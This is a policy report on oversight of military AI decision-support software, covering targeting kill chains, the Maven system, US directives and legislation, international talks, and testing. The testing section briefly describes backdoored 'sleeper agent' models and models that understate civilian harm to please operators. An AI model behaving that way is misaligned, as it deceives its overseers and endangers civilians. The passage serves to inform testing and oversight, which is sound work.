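# Governing military AI decision support under time pressure, civilian harm and escalation risk

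## How AI decision support leads to a strike, and how to judge its oversight

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human who decides. Armed forces use such systems to spot vehicles in drone video, merge intelligence from many sources, list possible targets and match weapons to them. An AI-DSS is not itself an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. This distinction matters for policy because Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not cover software that only recommends, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It matters less in the operations room, where the person who formally decides may be choosing from a list that software has already cut down. Nadibaidze,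 Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the usual name but warn that the word "support" implies a benefit, and write that in many cases the software seems to diminish the human role.

Governments and armed forces can govern AI decision support systems by defining which software the rules cover, testing it before they buy it, agreeing terms of use with suppliers, requiring a person to approve each attack, requiring target checks, funding offices that track civilian harm, and limiting what automated defences may do. War strains all of these measures at particular points between the first sensor reading and the explosion.

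### Rules, trained models and language models

Decision-support software has existed since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Early programs ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. When the output is wrong, someone can usually find the rule or number that caused the error.

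Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with statistical patterns that software extracts from examples. For example, developers train a model on many labelled pictures of tanks, and the model then labels new pictures. This method handles far messier data than any rule-writer could anticipate. However, people often cannot trace how the model got from input to output, and its accuracy can drop when the light or the setting differs from the training pictures.

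Large language models (LLMs) are trained on very broad collections of text and code. In military software they translate intercepted messages, summarise documents and answer questions typed in plain English. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections from other models. LLMs introduce their own kind of error by producing fluent but invented text, such as a confidently worded translation of a phrase they have misinterpreted.

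One platform may contain all three, so a complaint about "the AI" often doesn't identify the part that failed. Wood and colleagues also separate software that processes intelligence from software that produces a target nomination, which is a proposal, not yet approved, to attack a person, object or place. Both can make the same mistake, but in a target nomination the mistake is one step from an attack.

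### From sensor to strike

Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian deaths in war, uses a fictional case in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* to show how AI decision support leads to a strike. Two neighbouring countries are at war, and one army is watching a town across the border. It collects satellite images, phone signals and footage from hacked street cameras. People chose where to point the sensors, and software stores and labels the data that comes in. A faulty sensor or a mislabelled record introduces errors that go unnoticed at this stage, because everyone who later uses the data treats it as accurate.

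In the next step, detection, algorithms compare satellite images over time and flag changes. In a month they flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, and an analyst starts to watch the centre. The algorithm has detected only that the centre looks different from before. The trucks would look much the same if a charity had started handing out food there.

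The army then logs every phone that enters the area. One phone sends a text message, which software intercepts and translates, and the translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. Software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gathers his social media posts, calls and recorded movements. Combining separate sources into one picture is called data fusion. It saves an enormous amount of work, but it can also make weak evidence look strong. Software translates Christo's posts too, so a single flaw in the translation software could produce what look like two separate reasons to suspect him.

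The army's software then ranks residents, scoring them from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and classifies anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. Somebody chose that threshold, and if they had set it at eight, he would have stayed off the list. An operator has to review the evidence before confirming, but the message has triggered an emergency procedure that allows three minutes. The operator looks at only some of the evidence and confirms. Wood and colleagues describe a real counterpart, an Israeli system called Lavender. According to journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, it ranks people by a risk score drawn from phone metadata, social connections and changes of address.

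Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate the choice of weapon with a second fictional case, which continues from the point Christo's has reached. The software pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions and shows the analyst several options. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in the area, and the one munition left has a larger blast radius. The software can make mistakes here because its data on the location of friendly forces is old, or because its developers rewarded the wrong thing in training. The analyst can also make a mistake by considering only the options on the screen and overlooking the option to wait.

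The software also estimates civilian harm from the weapon's effects and the buildings nearby. The commander and a military lawyer use the estimate to judge proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. But the estimate includes only civilians who appear in the data. If the map lists the community centre as disused and the software has marked Christo as a fighter, the expected civilian toll is near zero. Misidentifying people or buildings therefore stops the proportionality check from limiting the resulting harm. This is why the law of war also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify targets and spare civilians.

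In Christo's case the commanders quickly sign off on the intelligence report, which the system itself has generated, and send a surveillance drone. The drone's vision software labels four people loading crates as "military-aged males", going by their size and gait. The analyst urgently recommends a strike before the trucks leave. Approval can take several forms at this point:

- Human approval means that no attack proceeds until a person authorises it (a "human in the loop").
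- Under supervised autonomy the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it ("human on the loop").
- Advance authorisation is permission, given beforehand, for a system to engage anything that meets set criteria in a set area and period.

US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a stricter standard that they define in various ways. Christo's commanders keep full human approval, but it is a weak check because they read a summary that software wrote from the same data that produced the score. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes them more likely to sign off.

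If the commander agrees, software can help guide the weapon and display the video, but someone has to keep watching and have a working way to abort, since a child may walk up to the trucks between approval and impact. After the strike, software compares before-and-after images and reports the damage. A collapsed roof counts as a success whether the crates held rockets or flour. Unless people find out who died and what was in the building, the original mistake stays in the data and helps shape the next list.

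Airwars wrote its story so that things go wrong at nearly every stage. The story is useful for identifying where errors can enter, but not for estimating how often they do.

### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

The best-documented real system is the Maven Smart System, a US platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and manages target nominations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current version using company documents, public demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In 2024 the platform drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A user can select it, compare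 nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch the result in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

The platform's language functions have run on Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that users can sort targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance, and that after a strike the system can go through damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An unnamed official told Manson that LLMs made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without a measurement to support it.

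The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure that Vision of Humanity attributes to Central Command. The Washington Post, relying on two people familiar with the process, reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of possible targets during the planning, with coordinates and a priority order. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays both figures. Later accounts often merged them. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, for example, says Maven helped to "pick and prioritize around 1,000 targets". That may be true in the loose sense that most strikes passed through the platform at some stage. But the Post's report does not establish that software nominated 1,000 targets in a day, or what share of the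 targets struck first appeared on a list generated by software.

The later totals are also counts of strikes. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In April, the White House put the total above 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Airwars calculates that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in Gaza over the first 23 days of its 2023 campaign. In the first four days in Iran, American and Israeli forces together hit more than twice as many targets as that rate would produce in four days, though the American average over 38 days was lower than the Israeli average in Gaza. The comparison is rough because militaries may count "targets" differently, but it suggests that the extraordinary part was the opening burst, for which planners had time to prepare.

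Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Its performance in the war is much harder to judge. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on it to Al-Monitor (2026), and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds it unclear how much human oversight the AI-enabled functions received.

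### The case for speed, and for sparing civilians

Armed forces want a higher operational tempo, the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions, partly because targets move. If a missile launcher moves every hour, a force has at most an hour to strike it at each location. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools let commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". There is also far more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

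An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The result comes from exercises rather than combat, and the passage of the assessment that CSIS quotes gives no error rate for either group. Even a much smaller efficiency gain would explain why commands want the software.

Supporters also argue that AI decision support can reduce harm to civilians. An analyst who sees radar, video and intercepted messages together should misidentify fewer buildings. If the software shows where civilians are, a commander can choose a smaller weapon or a different hour. CSIS goes further and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the evidence for that is thin. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence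 Agency, which managed Maven's vision models, has claimed that they match or beat people at detecting and tracking objects. Those tasks do not include establishing whose truck a model has detected.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, doubts that AI will reduce it automatically. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, he says that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks will make the same error faster. He adds that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them." If he is right, AI could still reduce civilian harm, but militaries would have to specify those features when they buy it.

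Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, also disputes the military argument. He told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. According to sources cited by Axios, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. The continued attacks count against speed as a strategy, but they do not show that the software chose badly. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do.

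### Four pressures and five questions

Four situations put the most strain on oversight:

- Too many recommendations: software nominates targets faster than people can check them.
- Civilian deaths: an attack kills people whom the law protects, and the force has to find out why while it carries on fighting.
- Mass drone attacks: so many drones arrive at once that defenders cannot approve each shot separately.
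- A defensive move that looks like an attack: an adversary responds to what it thinks it sees, and the result is inadvertent escalation, a conflict that grows because one side reads the other's action as more threatening than its authors meant it to be.

An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure comes from dividing the time by the number of strikes, not from observing decisions. Each decision could have taken longer, because several teams can work in parallel and planners had compiled targets before the war began. Still, the figure shows why a procedure designed for a handful of strikes a day cannot be used unchanged at this pace.

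Christo's case suggests five questions to put to any rule, office or technical limit that is supposed to help.

1. Does it cover the system? A rule that applies only to weapons would miss almost everything that went wrong, since the translation, the score and the report all came before any weapon was involved. Software for logistics or general intelligence can matter too, if its output later feeds a targeting decision.

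2. Does it act in time? The operator had three minutes. A yearly audit may well improve next year's strikes and can do nothing for the people at the community centre.

3. Does it draw on independent information? A second officer who reads the same generated report adds a signature and very little else. A call to a human translator would have tested the one fact that set off the emergency. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a second AI system that attacks each recommendation as a critic would, which could expose bad reasoning. If it works from the same outdated map, it will miss the same school or clinic.

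4. Can it stop the action? In British practice a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all. Their advice protects someone only if the strike waits for it, or if a person with the authority to halt the attack hears it before the weapon lands.

5. Does it leave a record? After a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. To do the same for Christo they would need the original message as well as its translation, the evidence behind the score, the version of the software that calculated it, and a log of which items the operator opened in those three minutes.

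## Which systems the rules cover

The main US policy on military autonomy covers only weapon systems, so it misses the stages where most of the failures in Christo's case occurred. The opening page of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, limits its subject to "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". Congress and the Pentagon are now arguing about whether the directive should also cover software that only makes recommendations.

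### Where Directive 3000.09 draws the line

The directive sorts weapons by whether the weapon or an operator picks the target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With many guided missiles, for example, a pilot picks an aircraft and the missile steers itself towards it.

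These definitions have barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person.

An AI-DSS fits neither definition because it only makes recommendations. Maven, for example, does not engage targets by itself. The directive's requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons therefore don't apply to an AI-DSS. Developers of those weapons must test them under realistic conditions and design them to allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before development and again before fielding.

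Under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may itself look for potential targets, identify them, cue them to an operator and prioritize the chosen ones, so long as the operator does the choosing. An AI-DSS does very similar things. If a computer aboard an armed drone performs these functions, the developers must test it as part of the weapon, but, oddly, the directive does not apply to a server on another continent that performs them and sends the result to the drone's crew.

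A lawyer could dispute this. The US military's general definition of a weapon system includes related equipment, and a targeting server with a direct link to a launcher might qualify. But the House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the directive to such software, which suggests that not everyone thinks the directive already covers it.

### One truck, two attacks

Suppose a commander sends a small armed drone over a valley for an hour with permission to attack any radar truck it finds. The drone's vision model recognises a radar truck, and the drone dives into it without anyone having approved an attack on that particular truck.

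Now suppose the same vision model runs on a server, examines video from an unarmed drone and marks the same truck. A targeting officer sees a picture, coordinates and a confidence score of 91 percent. Twenty other nominations are waiting. The officer looks at this one for eight seconds and approves it, and a guided missile flies to the coordinates.

The armed drone is an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, its developers must test the vision model together with the rest of the drone. They must also design the drone to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or to stop or ask for further instructions. For the second attack, the directive requires testing of the missile's guidance but not of the model that found the truck.

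Suppose further that the truck is a television van with a dish on its roof, and that the model makes the same error in both cases. Human approval has two advantages here. Unlike the drone's commander, the officer has a chance to catch the error. The officer also knows which vehicle the missile will hit, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know the exact target, time or place, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

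Still, a picture and a score give the officer little reason to refuse. The drone's commander may have exercised more judgment than the officer did, for instance by checking beforehand that broadcasters never use the valley road. The example shows that a person can make the formal choice, on which the directive's categories depend, while contributing almost no judgment. Because the example is invented, it isn't evidence of how often people catch such errors in eight seconds. Experiments on rapid approval would have to measure that.

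### The argument for leaving recommendations out

The Pentagon says publicly that its AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An official told Bloomberg this in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The argument for leaving AI-DSS outside the weapons directive builds on this position: a human makes the decision and is already bound by existing law, and a recommendation isn't a weapon.

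Under formal US procedure, a human may well make the decision, but this leaves open what the human decides about. An officer who approves one item on a long list has decided only on that item. Bryan Clark directs a defence centre at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, he says that planners now ask software what to attack, what to attack it with and how to arrange the attack. In the older process, he says, many planners with different expertise checked each other along the way.

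The claim also describes current practice, which the Pentagon expects to change. In the revised targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026 without telling the public, the Pentagon envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg's reporters read the document, and NDTV also quotes a passage suggesting that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. If the software in such a system can fire, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon and the directive applies. But "actions" might also mean ordering more surveillance, moving aircraft or sending a finished strike plan to a commander, all of which software could initiate while remaining outside the directive.

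**Existing law binds the human.** This is the best of the three claims. The law of war applies whatever tools an officer uses, so deliberately bombing a clinic is already illegal without a new treaty. The law also requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and respect proportionality.

Mistaken bombings are harder to address under the law of war, which generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who relied in good faith on clear but false information may have broken no rule, even though people died because of a badly tested program. The law also doesn't set a minimum test score for vision models, a maximum age for map data or how long forces must keep their logs.

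Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the duty to take feasible precautions applies to the people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and that an army that verifies targets with untested software is arguably already failing in that duty. That seems right, but it leaves each armed force to work out its own standard, mostly in secret. A legal duty on the people who use a weapon also doesn't remove the need to test it, since the same law binds the crew that fires a missile and nobody concludes from this that the Pentagon can stop testing missiles.

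A recommendation is not a weapon in everyday language, but the law is less clear. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires states to check the legality of any new weapon or other new "means or method of warfare". Some lawyers argue that this wider category includes targeting software. The directive's glossary already treats cueing and ranking targets as weapon functions when the computer is in the weapon, so the distinction between a recommendation and a weapon can't rest on what the software does.

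A more practical objection may matter most to the people who would have to carry out a wider rule. Almost anything can influence an attack, including a weather forecast, a fuel spreadsheet or a translation app, and suppliers can change software far more often than they can change a missile. If each significant update needed approval from several senior officials, the approval process would stall or, more likely, people would label their updates insignificant. William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, wants legislators to oversee AI in targeting but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

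That is a good argument against requiring the directive's senior review for every piece of software. It is a much weaker argument against lighter duties, such as testing a model on realistic data, recording which version produced a nomination and making one official responsible for withdrawing it. A force could apply these duties first to software that names possible targets or proposes attacks, then to the software that produces the translations and scores it uses. Some borderline cases would still be hard to classify, as with weapons.

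### The guidance that already applies

The Pentagon has guidance that covers decision support. A 2021 memo listed six tenets of "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how well developers follow the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

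Most of the project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the tools in operations, which is perhaps more reassuring than finding none. Ten projects are too few to estimate rates for the other 290 or so, and some were at an early stage.

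The broadest guidance for an AI-DSS is weak. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the document is "a memo, right, at the end of the day". It sets out what the department would like but lacks the status of a department instruction. The office that teaches people how to apply it had permission to hire ten staff in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts and seemed unlikely to fill more.

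### The order to rewrite the directive

Pentagon officials agree that the directive is out of date, though not necessarily for the reasons above. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing on 19 May at which Senator Joni Ernst pointed out that the department wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. She added that it was connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing threats from adversaries and lessons from Iran.

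Michael's examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile after launch. Neither recommends targets to a person. He may also have had decision support in mind, but his answer concerned how much autonomy to allow in different weapons and defences. Even an extensive revision along those lines might not change whether the rules cover Maven. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), Noah Tan argues for a narrower change, an update to the definitions, because officials and others still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

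On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days to do so, according to Formosa Deportiva's version of a Bloomberg story, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. If that period began on the day of signing, it ended on 3 September.

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public text of a replacement. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without saying so, as it kept quiet about its new targeting doctrine in April. But outsiders can't currently tell whether a new directive would cover decision support, keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or relax the senior reviews. The 2023 text is still the one they can read and hold the department to.

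### Two texts in Congress

Congress has been trying to write its own rules for military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The House and Senate armed services committees took different approaches.

The House committee's text addresses this gap directly. It would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, then lists operational planning, target development, recommendations to engage and weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target). Clark calls this a "big change". The guidelines would almost certainly cover Maven's target lists and weapon options, and probably Christo's score too, since analysts used it to develop a target.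 Whether they would cover the translation of his message is less clear, and would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted "materially influence".

The House text's weakness is that it specifies little about what the guidelines should contain. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes it as sparer than the Senate version and more deferential to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would have to consider many of the issues the Senate raised but could settle them as it liked.

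The Senate committee's version is much more specific. According to Liang, systems within its framework would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to make supervision possible
- a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- testing in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt
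- compliance with the law of war, the rules of engagement and department policy

The committee would also write the directive's existing review process into law, so that a future defence secretary could not remove it unilaterally. An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because the attacks that killed the wrong people give a force only a small sample to learn from.

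The provision on records would help with AI-DSS more than anything else on the list if it applies to them, but that is uncertain. The Senate sections concern autonomous weapons and military AI together, and many of the requirements make most sense for a machine that is about to act. A termination switch has an obvious meaning on an armed drone, but its meaning for a target list would have to be specified. It might mean withdrawing a faulty model and flagging every nomination the model had produced. The House wording is clearer about which systems it covers.

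The Senate would give the additional work of testing to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two-thirds.

The two chambers differ less on incident reporting than they do in general. The House committee's bill has its own programme to identify, track and fix AI problems in development, buying and use, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The programme would apply to AI systems across the department, so coverage would not depend on whether software counts as a weapon.

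The Senate text also forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill. Here again, the text covers the decision to use a weapon but not the advice that shapes it, and the danger is much greater. The prohibition would not stop a president from choosing among options that software had prepared, though there may be good reasons to let software help analysts study possible targets years before any crisis.

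Combining the House's scope with the Senate's requirements would produce the strongest result for decision support, but it is not yet known whether negotiators have done so. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee had approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9 (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*), but the full Senate never passed it. Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran. Even so, committee staff began to reconcile the two texts in September (The Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*).

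On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill together with a stopgap measure to fund the government beyond 11 December. He said the defence bill was in good enough shape to pass if it was paired with another bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that negotiators had still not settled questions about military funding and limits on operations against Iran. As of 3 December neither set of AI provisions was law. In mid-November the Legal 500 considered enactment likely, but the senior Democrat on the House committee, Adam Smith, was unsure that Trump would sign a compromise. Negotiators could also drop the AI provisions from an agreed bill without attracting much attention, since the provisions are a small part of a much larger dispute over funding and Iran.

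### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

International negotiators have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These talks leave out AI-DSS because the usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems where a person approves each strike, however quickly. Even a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons would therefore not change the situation of the officer who has eight seconds to decide.

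Even on the narrower question there is no treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

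Around 100 countries supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed beginning formal negotiations, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions need consensus among the convention's 128 parties, so any one government can block them. The Guardian found that Russia had dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported or could accept a new protocol, though it has obvious reasons to value autonomous weapons.

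China is harder to place in either group. In earlier papers for the talks, it accepted the idea of banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but one defining feature it listed was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a manufacturer could escape the definition by adding an off switch.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. It regretted that the conference had produced no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote a month earlier. States can pass a resolution in the Assembly by majority vote, which is one reason campaigners keep considering it as another route to a treaty. But a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to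 join. The Red Cross has separately warned that decision-support software can weaken human judgment about the use of force, though its treaty proposal is about weapons.

### Wider agreements and weaker duties

Decision support does appear in several broader initiatives. The table compares what each covers with what it obliges anyone to do.

| Instrument | Does it cover AI-DSS? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
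| UN weapons-convention talks | No, unless the software is part of a weapon that selects and engages by itself | No instrument yet; experts have two years to develop one |
| UN exchanges on military AI, June 2026 | Yes | None; discussion only |
| REAIM summits | Yes | Voluntary statements |
| US-led Political Declaration | Yes | Voluntary commitments |
| EU AI Act | Not when the use is exclusively military | Binding law |

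The UN's informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 grew out of General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain. One of these, in December 2024, asked governments for their views, particularly on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This allowed governments to discuss target nomination, intelligence analysis and planning software at the UN. The exchanges let states compare positions, but they had no mandate to draft rules.

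The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI in general. They were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Support has fallen as the texts have become more detailed. The United States and China both backed the short call to action in The Hague, but China did not endorse the longer Seoul document. In A Coruña, 35 of the roughly 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

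The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first of those summits. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Its commitments would suit an AI-DSS rather well. Endorsing states undertake to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems throughout their lives, and to train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. These commitments are only political, with no inspections or penalties, and states do not have to publish test results that would help others judge whether they comply.

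The European Union's AI Act is binding, carries fines and sets detailed duties on testing, records and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, and defence lies largely outside the Union's powers to regulate the internal market. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so a company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies still has to comply for the civilian product. If an army uses that system only for targeting, the Act does not apply to that use, and the army has to rely on its own tests or on whatever it can get the supplier to promise.

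## Testing, procurement and supplier limits

Before an army starts using an AI-DSS, it can test the software and agree terms with the company that makes it. The United States has written a good deal of policy on both, and in 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers went to court over the terms.

### What a test has to measure

A buyer can learn very little about a targeting model from a single accuracy score. The model can raise a false alarm, for example by labelling a bread van as a missile launcher, or it can miss a real launcher. False alarms endanger civilians and misses endanger the force's own troops, so testers need both rates. They need to measure each rate separately for each kind of terrain and weather, and for enemies who do and don't build decoys.

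Testing a model across many conditions quickly becomes expensive. If a model raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 trials without a false alarm. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two levels of enemy deception make 24 combinations, so showing this for each one takes about 7,200 trials. In practice, testers settle for an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which they have shown that the model performs acceptably, and commanders are supposed to use the model only in those conditions.

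A model that does well on a test range can still be wrong about most of what it flags in the field, where targets may be much rarer. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of launchers and mislabels 1 percent of other trucks as launchers. On a range with 50 launchers and 50 ordinary trucks, it flags 45 launchers and, on average, half a truck, so about 99 percent of its flags are correct. In a province with 10 launchers among 10,000 trucks, it flags nine launchers and about 100 ordinary trucks, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. The model's error rates haven't changed, but an officer who learned on the range to trust its flags would now be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

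Conditions also change after the test, and engineers call the resulting loss of performance "drift". In a war, the enemy causes some of it on purpose. If launchers under canvas keep getting bombed, their crews may start hiding them in refrigerated lorries, which do not appear in the training pictures.

Some faults are hard to find by ordinary testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with to behave normally in tests and misbehave when a trigger appears. They also warn that a model may learn to favour easily confirmed targets of little value, or may understate expected civilian harm because the operator seems to want the strike. Researchers have observed these kinds of failure in experiments with advanced models, but the experiments don't show how often they occur in fielded targeting software. Testers could check whether a system understates harm to please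 the operator by giving it the same case twice, once with a hint that the commander is keen to attack.

Testers can't learn from the model alone how many of its false alarms an officer will approve, which is what matters in the end. They could mix known false nominations into a realistic stream and count how many the officers approve, along with how many genuine ones they reject. The nominations would have to arrive at a wartime rate, because testers learn little about how an officer decides in eight seconds by giving the same officer ten minutes.

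Test results also matter legally. In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. That is hard to judge if nobody has tested the model in similar conditions.

### An invented targeting program goes through procurement

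The Pentagon buys much of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which it introduced in 2020 to replace slow, hardware-style purchasing. A team writes strategies for testing, security and support in the Planning Phase, then builds and releases the software in short cycles in the Execution Phase.

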